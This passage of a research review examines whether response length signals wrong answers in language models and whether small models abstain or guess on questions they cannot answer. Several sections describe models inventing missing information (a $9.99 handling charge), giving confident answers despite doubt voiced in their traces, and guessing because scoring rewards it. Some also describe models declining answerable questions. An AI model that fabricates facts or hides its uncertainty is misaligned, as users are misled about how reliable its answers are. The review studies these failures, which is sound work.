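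Length was a worse signal of a wrong answer on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500 in all eight models, with an AUROC 0.079 to 0.220 lower. Two of the four are multiple-choice, which explains part of the drop. Pooling the four may explain more of it, because a pooled AUROC also compares right answers on one benchmark with wrong answers on another. Qwen3-8B with thinking on averaged 16,058 tokens on AIME problems and 4,896 on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro, so many right AIME answers were probably longer than wrong MMLU-Pro ones. A user who applied one length cut-off to every kind of question would have the same problem.

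### Very hard questions

The signal nearly disappears on the hardest dataset in Devic and colleagues' study, SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The 32B thinking models got 39% to 46% of these right, and length had an AUROC between 0.554 and 0.638. For the 7B thinking models, the AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.533, which is close to chance.

Across the ten datasets, response length was generally a better sign of a wrong answer where the 32B models were more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and how well length worked was 0.63 to 0.74 for the three thinking models plotted. Stated confidence followed much the same pattern, so it would not be a good substitute on hard questions. None of the 32B models scored below 37% on any dataset, so these results don't cover questions that a model almost always gets wrong.

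Lucky guesses are one reason for the weakness on multiple-choice questions. Nothing in a model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so guesses limit how well any signal can do. Althoubi calculates this limit by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the chance of guessing right, the share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is:

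K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

The first term is the share of right answers that the model got through ability, and the second is the share it got by luck. A perfect signal would rank every answer in the first group above every wrong answer, but it could rank those in the second group no better than chance.

For example, Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its usable answers right on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. By this formula, it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 53% of its right answers were guesses. No signal could then have an AUROC above about 0.735.

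But guessing doesn't explain the SuperGPQA results. Skywork-OR1 got 44.3% right, so even if every question had only four options, guessing would limit the AUROC to about 0.79, and more options would raise that limit. The AUROC of length was only 0.571 with the prompt that asked for a number. As with the medical questions, the cause may be missing facts, which a model can lack whether it answers quickly or slowly.

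Response length can still help identify wrong answers when a model's accuracy is low. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B got only 19% of its AIME attempts right, yet length had an AUROC of at least 0.757 on all of Althoubi's open-ended mathematics sets. AIME problems vary a lot in difficulty, and the few that a weak model solves are probably the easier ones, which need less working.

If a model never solves any problem in a set, AUROC can't be calculated for that set, because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. The lengths of those responses can then only be compared with the lengths of right answers to other, easier problems. The claim about small models describes this situation, and published AUROC values provide little information about it.

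### Small models

It is unclear whether length is a weaker signal in small models. In tests by Devic and colleagues, length averaged about 0.65 across the two 7B thinking models and about 0.72 across the four 32B ones, but these models also differ in training. The most closely matched 7B and 32B models, Nemotron-7B and R1-Distill-32B, had almost identical averages of 0.669 and 0.672. Both started from versions of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning and learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1.

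Althoubi's results show no consistent effect of model size either. On MATH-500, response length was a better sign of a wrong answer for the 7B Olmo model than for the 32B one, and about as good a sign for Qwen3-8B with thinking on as for Qwen3-32B. Neither study tested models below 7 billion parameters, so the signal could still be weaker in 1B to 4B models.

### Longer on average, with heavy overlap

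Several other studies compare the lengths of right and wrong answers. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three larger thinking models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, on four benchmarks. They left out capped responses. The median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark.

Even so, the lengths of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily, and length predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of only 0.686. The ratios also pool all three models, so a model that writes more and makes more mistakes than the others would widen the gap even if it didn't write more on hard questions.

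The gap is smaller in *Beyond Accuracy*, where wrong responses averaged 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones, again excluding capped responses. On Medmarks, the set of medical tests, wrong responses were also longer in models of every size.

The ratio of average lengths can be a poor guide to how well length signals a wrong answer. Devic and colleagues trained two 7B models, one with GRPO and one with the variant, and tested them on TriviaQA. The GRPO model's wrong responses were 3.6 times as long as its right ones on average, but only 1.3 times as long by median, so a few very long responses produced most of the gap. For the variant model, the ratios were 1.3 and 1.2. Yet length was a slightly better signal for the variant model, with an AUROC of 0.683, than for the GRPO model, with 0.643.

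### What length misses

Braun and colleagues also tested the effect of lengthening a reasoning trace without changing the answer. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty trace. They then filled the trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000) and kept the same answer, checking each time that it was still the model's most likely one.

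A length signal would make the padded answer look far less reliable, although nothing relevant had changed. The padding also raised measures that add up uncertainty over all tokens, and it lowered those that average it because the model could easily predict the next number. The experiment shows that filler can distort these measures, but not whether longer reasoning causes errors.

Natural responses can contain filler too. The pruned 7B models from the previous section often stated the right answer early and then kept generating text for thousands of tokens. When such a response does end, its length makes a correct answer look wrong.

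To find out how much other signals add, Braun and colleagues sorted responses into ten groups of similar length and calculated AUROC within each group. Length itself then falls to 0.524, as it must. These are the results for length and three other signals:

| Signal | AUROC over all responses | AUROC at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
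| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR runs the model again several times with small random changes to its parameters. It seemed slightly better than length at revealing wrong answers, but it lost much of its advantage over chance when the responses compared were similar in length. Average entropy lost very little of its advantage, so it carries information that length doesn't.

Braun and colleagues' own method, the U-Lens, multiplies average entropy by a measure of doubt taken from the model's internal state at the end of the trace. They built that measure by finding the directions in the internal state that correspond to lists of words expressing doubt or certainty. The method needs access to the model's internals but no marked answers. Over all responses, it beats a simple token count by only 0.025. Braun and colleagues also mention Grünefeld and colleagues (2026), who use marked answers to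 train a classifier on how uncertainty rises and falls over a trace.

### Wrong answers often repeat

Length can't show whether a wrong answer was a guess. Repeated attempts give some evidence, because a model that guesses at random should give different wrong answers each time. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n of the attempts are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the index is:

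C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose a model gets five of eight attempts wrong, and its wrong answers are 353 three times, 17 once and 41 once. Only 353 repeats, so the index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five wrong answers were the same and 0 if all were different.

Here are the averages for Qwen3-8B, with the value that even guessing among the wrong options would give:

| Benchmark | Thinking on | Thinking off | Even guessing |
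|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | near 0 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | near 0 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | near 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.333 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.111 |

The model's wrong answers repeat far more often than random guesses would, so many of them must come from a consistent mistake or a preference for certain answers. A preference could still produce a guess in the sense used here. For example, a model with no idea of the answer might nearly always choose the same option.

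Thinking made wrong answers repeat more in both Qwen3 models on all five benchmarks. Thinking also leaves a different set of problems unsolved, but that doesn't fully explain the increase. When Althoubi compared only the problems that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode, wrong answers still repeated more with thinking in all nine comparisons that had enough data. A fixed preference for an option's position can't easily explain the increase either, because the parameters and the options were the same in both modes.

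Agreement between attempts is a better signal than length of whether an answer is right, though it isn't proof, because wrong answers also repeat. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, agreement among eight attempts had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other benchmarks, against 0.868 and 0.739 for length. However, measuring agreement takes eight responses instead of one.

Length and other confidence signals did not help choose among the eight answers. Plain voting picks the most common answer. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers that looked more reliable, across eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

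A signal can have a high AUROC and still fail to help in choosing between answers to the same problem. Much of what length detects is probably the difference between easy and hard problems, which doesn't help with that choice. Length may also carry some signal within a problem, since the comparison of people and models found that failed traces were longer than successful ones on the same puzzle. Althoubi's test doesn't cover rules that stop a response or withhold an answer when a signal is poor.

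### How common could quick guesses be?

The AUROC of length limits how many wrong answers can be short. If a wrong answer is shorter than the model's median right answer, fewer than half of the right answers are shorter still, so it contributes less than 0.5 to the AUROC. Any other wrong answer contributes at most 1. If a share g of the wrong answers are shorter than the median right answer, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − g/2.

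For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with thinking on, this means that at most 26% of wrong answers were shorter than the median right answer (2 × (1 − 0.868)). The maximum is 32% with thinking off, and 21% for the 7B Olmo model. Some of the responses counted as wrong were cut off at the length limit. They may account for as many as 13% of Qwen3-8B's failures on MATH-500 with thinking on, and excluding that many would raise the maximum from 26% to about 30%.

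Quick guesses therefore can't be the usual way these small models fail on MATH-500. But with thinking on, Qwen3-8B gets 96% of its MATH-500 attempts right, so its errors there are mostly slips on problems it can solve. On SuperGPQA, the AUROC of length for the 7B thinking models is close to 0.5, meaning that wrong answers are shorter than right ones about half the time. That doesn't rule out quick guesses being common.

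The clearest sign of quick guessing comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small instruct model, on NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions with free-form answers. Length had an AUROC of 0.422 with the prompt that asked for a phrase and 0.439 with the prompt that asked for a number. With 1,000 questions, values that far below 0.5 are unlikely to be chance. In about 57% of pairs, the wrong answer was shorter than the right one, so a user who trusted shorter answers would have done slightly worse than one who ignored length.

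The two 7B thinking models, with values between 0.613 and 0.740, and the 32B instruct model did not show this reversal on these questions. The effect also depends on the prompt, since the value for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 0.647 when the prompt asked for up to five candidate answers. This may be because the model listed more candidates when it was less sure. A question about a single fact may leave little to reason about, so the model's short wrong answers don't show that it stopped reasoning too soon.

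## Do smaller models abstain less than larger ones?

Smaller models don't consistently abstain less. On questions that have no answer, an 8B model abstains about as often as a 405B model from the same family. On factual questions that are too hard for them, some small models nearly always give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But one 1.7B model rarely does this, and less often than some of the strongest models available. Training seems to affect abstention more than size does. Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual questions or questions with missing information, not from hard reasoning problems.

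### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so they also measured precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the usual mistake was answering a question that had no answer.

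Three of the datasets were made for the study by taking ordinary mathematics and science questions and deleting everything before the final sentence. A word problem about a baker's week might become just "How much money did she make?"

Among Llama instruct models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to recall averaged over all the datasets. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average recall, and Llama 3.1 8B was close behind the leading proprietary models.

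The type of question mattered much more than model size. Abstention recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer and nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

An average over such different datasets could hide opposite effects of model size. More accurate models abstained more on the word problems with missing information, but less on questions about events too recent for their training data. A more capable model may be better at noticing a missing number, but also more likely to have an outdated fact to give as an answer.

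The benchmark is a limited test of the claim about small models because it includes no model below 7 billion parameters, which leaves out the sizes that run on a phone. The model that judged the responses also made errors, so small differences between the tested models are hard to trust.

### The same size with different training

Training changed how often models abstained even when size stayed the same. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two thinking models with the instruct models they were made from. One pair has 70 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama 3.3 70B) and the other has 32 billion (s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B). The thinking models abstained 24% less on average, and abstention dropped even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had focused on. In one example, s1.1 made up information missing from a problem and then solved it.

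The token limit probably wasn't the cause. The thinking models had about 4,000 tokens for reasoning before they had to start a final answer, which might have made them answer too soon. But when Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, abstention stayed the same on one set of word problems and fell on another, while accuracy rose. The 70B thinking model followed the same trend, though changing the effort setting on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

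The reasoning traces often contained doubts that were missing from the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer gets less warning than one who also reads the trace.

The 24% figure comes from just two models, both much larger than a small model. The closest evidence for an 8B model comes from Tülu 3, whose developers trained a Llama 3.1 base model in stages and released a copy after each one. The first two stages, which train the model on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers, improved abstention on most types of question but worsened it on questions with missing context. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, reduced abstention. Training can therefore change how often an 8B model abstains, even though its size stays the same.

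### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests the claim about small models more directly than AbstentionBench does, because its questions have answers. The first version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The model had no search tool and had to give a short, exact answer.

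The prompt explicitly allows abstention. It tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer, because that is better than giving a wrong one. A second model then sorts each response into one of four categories. For a question about how much heat a type of coal product gives off, where the answer is 24.8, the categories work like this:

- "24.8" is correct;
- "25" is partially correct, because it isn't precise enough;
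- "28.0" is incorrect;
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four categories, the two main measures are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer, and leaving the score unchanged for an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

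The hallucination rate is a better measure for this claim than the number of abstentions, which depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly. Suppose a small model gets 10 questions out of 100 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45, while a large model gets 70 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 15. The small model abstains three times as often, but both models give wrong answers to half of the questions they don't get right, so both have a hallucination rate of 50%.

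A model can have a low hallucination rate without distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. It would also have an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first version's results. The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

### Small models that guess and small models that abstain

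The current version, released in October 2026, is harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier questions that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

With 1.7 billion parameters, LFM3-1.7B is small enough for a phone, yet it has one of the lowest hallucination rates in the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It gives a wrong answer to 8% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, compared with 4% for the two versions of Google's Gemini 4 listed ahead of it. Its accuracy isn't listed alongside that rate, so it may decline almost every question.

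The strongest model on the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is much more likely than LFM3-1.7B to guess instead of abstaining on a question it can't answer. At its highest effort setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The 12-point difference means it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It fails to give a right answer on 21%, so its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%. Users still see few wrong answers from it because it answers most questions correctly.

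For small models that do badly, the clearest figures come from the first version. In May 2026, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* gave results for the company's own models and several competitors. This table converts them to hallucination rates:

| Model | Parameters | Right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 17% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 7% | 85% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 7B | 9% | 94% |
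| LFM2-8B-A1B | 8B | 7% | 93% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8B | 9% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 8% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 15% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26B | 14% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30.5B | 19% | 86% |

Most of the small models tended to guess instead of abstaining. Granite 4.0 H Tiny gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions it did not answer correctly, although it had been told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better. But the three larger models did little better, with rates of 76% to 89%. The rates for small models ranged from 37% to 94%, so small size is a poor predictor of whether a model will abstain. Within the Gemma 4 family, the 8B model had the lowest rate and the 26B model the highest.

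The two 8B models from Liquid AI differ most, though they answer nearly the same number of questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, the older LFM2 would get about 7 right and 86 wrong, and would abstain or give a partial answer on the other 7. The newer LFM2.5 would get 9 right and 33 wrong, and would abstain or give a partial answer on 58.

Liquid AI added a training stage that rewards the model for abstaining on questions it can't reliably answer. It also trained the new model on about three times as much text and turned it into a thinking model, so the extra stage may not explain the whole improvement. The figures also come from Liquid AI, which developed the model. Still, the improvement is too large to come from the small gain in knowledge, and the number of parameters stayed the same.

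An even smaller model from the same company, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, had an index of −83, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At least 83% of all its answers must have been wrong, so its hallucination rate was also at least 83%. The 1.7B model with a rate of 8% has only half a billion more parameters, which can hardly explain so wide a gap, even allowing for the change in questions.

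### Why larger models still score better

Larger models score better on the index. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with −10 for OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort. The smaller models' lower scores could reflect more guessing, less knowledge or both, because the index combines knowledge with willingness to abstain.

At high effort, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, almost the same as the 83% for Qwen3.5-4B. This means that GPT-5 abstained only slightly more often than the 4B model on questions it couldn't answer. Yet its index was about −10, while the 4B model's was −52. If the 4B model had also got 39% right and kept its own hallucination rate, its index would have been about −12. Nearly the whole gap between them therefore comes from a difference in knowledge rather than in how often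 they abstain.

Jackson and colleagues also found that accuracy rose clearly with size across the open-weight models they tested, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored better on the index than other models of its size and some larger ones. Among the very large models, Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, which Artificial Analysis (2025) described as one of the lowest at the time. This low rate put it ahead of larger versions of Kimi K2 on the index.

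Comparing hallucination rates may also be slightly unfair to large models, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed, and these differ between models. A model that knows 79% of the answers fails mostly on the hardest questions, and it may half remember something relevant to some of them. A small model also fails many questions it knows nothing about, and complete ignorance might be easier to notice. Comparing models only on questions they all failed would remove this problem.

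### Hard questions with an explicit way to abstain

Models from one company can differ as much as models from different companies. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, each in two forms. The first form offers the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining is the only correct choice.

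The first form therefore tests hard questions, and the second tests questions that have no acceptable answer among the options. Each model answered both forms three times at high reasoning effort. The last two columns of this table are estimates from the published accuracy and abstention figures:

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when present | Wrong when present |
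|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% | 48% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 56% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 45% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 31% | 21% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 34% | 3% |

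The two ChatGPT 5.6 models almost never abstained, although they were wrong on more than 40% of the questions that had a right answer available. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the same questions and was wrong on about 3%. All three models come from the same developer, so a model's family is a poor guide to how often it will abstain.

Wilcox and colleagues call an abstention false when the right answer was among the options. That label is fair, but abstaining may still have been sensible if the model didn't know which option was right. Astra probably declined some questions it could have answered, since it got only 34% right, compared with 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. On AA-Omniscience's index, Astra would score about 31 on these questions and Sol about 16.

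Astra's results were very different on the second form of the question, which left out the right answer. Its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points, and it chose a wrong option about 26% of the time. So on most of the questions it would otherwise have got right, it seems to have chosen a wrong option instead of rejecting them all. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them.

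Abstaining on hard questions and recognizing that a question has no valid answer therefore seem to be separate abilities. The models might choose the option closest to what they expect, which works well when one of the options is right. Errors in the questions could also contribute, because language models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

Wilcox and colleagues do not list the models' sizes, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about small models. All eight are capable commercial models, so the results show that abstention can vary widely for reasons other than a lack of ability.

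### Is it size or training?

Older research gives some reason to expect larger models to abstain better. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which found that a model can estimate its chance of being right when given a suitable prompt. Larger models gave better-calibrated estimates.

Kadavath and colleagues' finding is compatible with the newer results because they asked models for a probability, while the newer benchmarks measure whether a model holds back an answer. A larger model may have better information about whether it is right and still not use it when deciding whether to answer. The thinking models on AbstentionBench did this when they expressed doubt in their traces and then gave a definite answer.

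The evidence suggests that training affects abstention more than model size does. Among the Llama instruct models, a fiftyfold increase in parameters made almost no difference to abstention on unanswerable questions. Changes in training made a clear difference at fixed sizes of 8B, 32B and 70B. When Liquid AI retrained its 8B model, the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 56 percentage points, far more than the gap between the typical small and large models in the same table.

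Size could still matter indirectly. A model must be able to distinguish facts it knows from facts it doesn't before training can teach it to abstain on the right questions, and very small models may be worse at this. LFM2.5's accuracy rose slightly, so it doesn't seem to have lost knowledge by learning to abstain. But it was also trained on much more text, which could have made up for correct answers lost to excess caution. Without a test that gives models of several sizes the same abstention training, it is hard to tell how small a model can be and still abstain selectively.

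### Recall and reasoning

AA-Omniscience is almost entirely a test of recall. Its answers are dates, names or numbers, which a model can't work out if it never learned them. The Arctic questions depend heavily on knowing what particular studies found, though a model can rule out some options by reasoning. AbstentionBench includes mathematics, but its unanswerable problems are hard because information is missing, not because the reasoning is difficult.

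Abstaining may be easier for a model on recall questions than on reasoning problems. If the model can't retrieve an answer, or several seem equally likely, it has a sign that it may be wrong before it writes anything. On a reasoning problem, it can make one mistake in many steps and still reach a definite answer that seems well supported. To abstain, it would have to find the mistake or recognize that the method was unreliable. A model that has learned to decline obscure factual questions could therefore still give wrong answers to competition problems.

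The results for small models on hard reasoning don't show whether they abstain less than larger ones, because most of those tests, including BeyondBench, gave the models no good way to decline. The strongest evidence that small models can abstain therefore comes from factual questions. Puzzles provide the strongest evidence that they stop early with a wrong answer, but those puzzles didn't offer the option to abstain.

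## Why do models answer problems they cannot solve instead of abstaining?

Most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who train and choose models by test scores favour models that guess. This explains why models answer, but not why some answer quickly, or whether their internal states indicate that the answer is probably wrong. Small models often answer questions that have no answer even though their internal states indicate the problem. When a question has an answer but is too hard, the internal states of larger models predict errors only moderately well, and the main experiments on this did not include small models.

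### One point for a right answer, nothing otherwise

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from OpenAI, compares language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, even 1%.

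They prove that when a grader awards only 0 or 1 and gives abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. A model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure, because some of the guesses will be right.

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains false statements.

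Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and the version to release, so the scores shape the models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, the model that guesses.

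Safeguards against guessing can also lower a model's leaderboard score. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, which is what ordinary leaderboards measure.

### When a wrong answer costs points

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining still earns none, answering earns on average:

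p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 60%, it loses 0.6 points. A penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's index, gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version.)

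Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

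These models were given a reason to abstain and still answered too often, so the scoring of that test can't explain their errors. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or learned to answer anyway in training that didn't penalize guesses.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

The argument doesn't explain why models give wrong answers quickly, because the calculation doesn't include the number of tokens. If more working raises the chance of being right, a model trained purely for its score should keep working for as long as the limit allows and guess only at the end. Instruct models often don't do this, and their very short answers to some of BeyondBench's puzzles probably lower their scores. Some other part of training must be responsible, perhaps the short example answers that instruct models learn from.

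It also doesn't explain why models differ so much. Developers all face roughly the same popular tests, yet some small models rarely guess on factual questions and others nearly always do. Developers can evidently resist the pressure to guess, for instance by penalizing errors during training.

The argument does not depend on model size either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 paper, calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that avoids hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions, doing simple arithmetic and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

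The 2025 paper separately explains why models produce plausible falsehoods in the first place. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, it can't learn arbitrary facts that the text barely mentions. Under simplified assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This explanation doesn't apply well to puzzles or competition problems, because a model can work out their answers without having seen them.

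When wrong answers aren't penalized, always answering is the best policy, however likely the model is to be right. A model would therefore learn to answer whether or not it can detect that a problem is beyond its ability. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence from inside the model or from its reasoning trace.

### Small thinking models and altered mathematics problems

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* looks for such evidence in five thinking models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of them small. The researchers gave the models the deliberately broken competition problems described earlier, with a 10,000-token limit, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

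The models abstained on only 17% (the distilled 8B Llama model) to 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the broken problems. In the two families with more than one size, the larger model abstained more. The rate rose from 21% for the distilled 7B Qwen model to 37% for the 14B one, and from 47% for Qwen3-8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B.

When the models failed to abstain, they sometimes made up the missing information and answered, as when one model invented a $9.99 handling charge. At other times they kept repeating the same reasoning until they hit the limit, even after writing that information was missing. The same small model can fail in both ways.

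To test whether the models' activations reflected the flaw, the researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on activations from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probe's accuracy rose over the reasoning trace and exceeded 80% for most models by the end.

The researchers also interrupted failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. The models then abstained correctly in more than half of the attempts that would have run to the limit, and in a notable share of those that would have ended in an invented answer. But the models were less confident in "I don't know" at these points than in attempts that ended in abstention. The researchers conclude that the models recognize the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it.

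"Err knowingly" is too strong a description. A probe can detect information that doesn't influence the model's answer, and late in a trace it may detect little more than the model's own written remarks about missing information. The researchers also report that the models could usually explain why a problem was unanswerable, but the request for an explanation had already revealed that it was. The interruptions are better evidence because the model produced the abstention itself.

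### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, seven of them small. They used three question sets, each mixing answerable questions with one kind of unanswerable question: those with no definite answer, those about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those that need several documents, one of which is missing.

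Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that typically begin an abstention and subtracted it from the highest score among all the others. If the difference is zero or more, the model is leaning towards an answer. This measure matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models already contained a good deal of information about answerability before they wrote anything. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen3.5-9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

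To find which components affect whether a model answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each one (the attention heads and the processing blocks between them). They tuned the gates to make the model answer answerable questions and decline the rest. While tuning, they also pushed all the gates to open in one run and to close in another. Components whose gates resisted the push mattered to the decision. These components, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of the total.

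A model passes text through its layers in order. Components that favour answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining came later. According to the researchers, the model builds up a preference for answering, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

They tested this by amplifying each group of components. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but even amplifying them a thousandfold didn't eliminate those answers. Amplifying the answering components almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

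A weak correction explains only part of the models' behavior, because they also abstained too much. Without any amplification, they declined 32% of the answerable questions, and strengthening the abstention components raised that to 41.5%. The models were therefore poor at telling which questions to answer, as well as too eager to answer. The circuit's components did contain some of the information they needed. A small classifier that read the components separately had an AUROC 0.08 higher than the model's own margin, so the model seems to lose useful detail when it adds them together.

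The circuit may help explain why instruct models answer quickly. If the preference for answering is largely settled before the first token, the model doesn't need to attempt the problem before committing to an answer. But the researchers explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors at issue in the claim about small models. Missing information is often visible in the question, while a puzzle's difficulty may become apparent only during the attempt.

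### "I give up", followed by an answer

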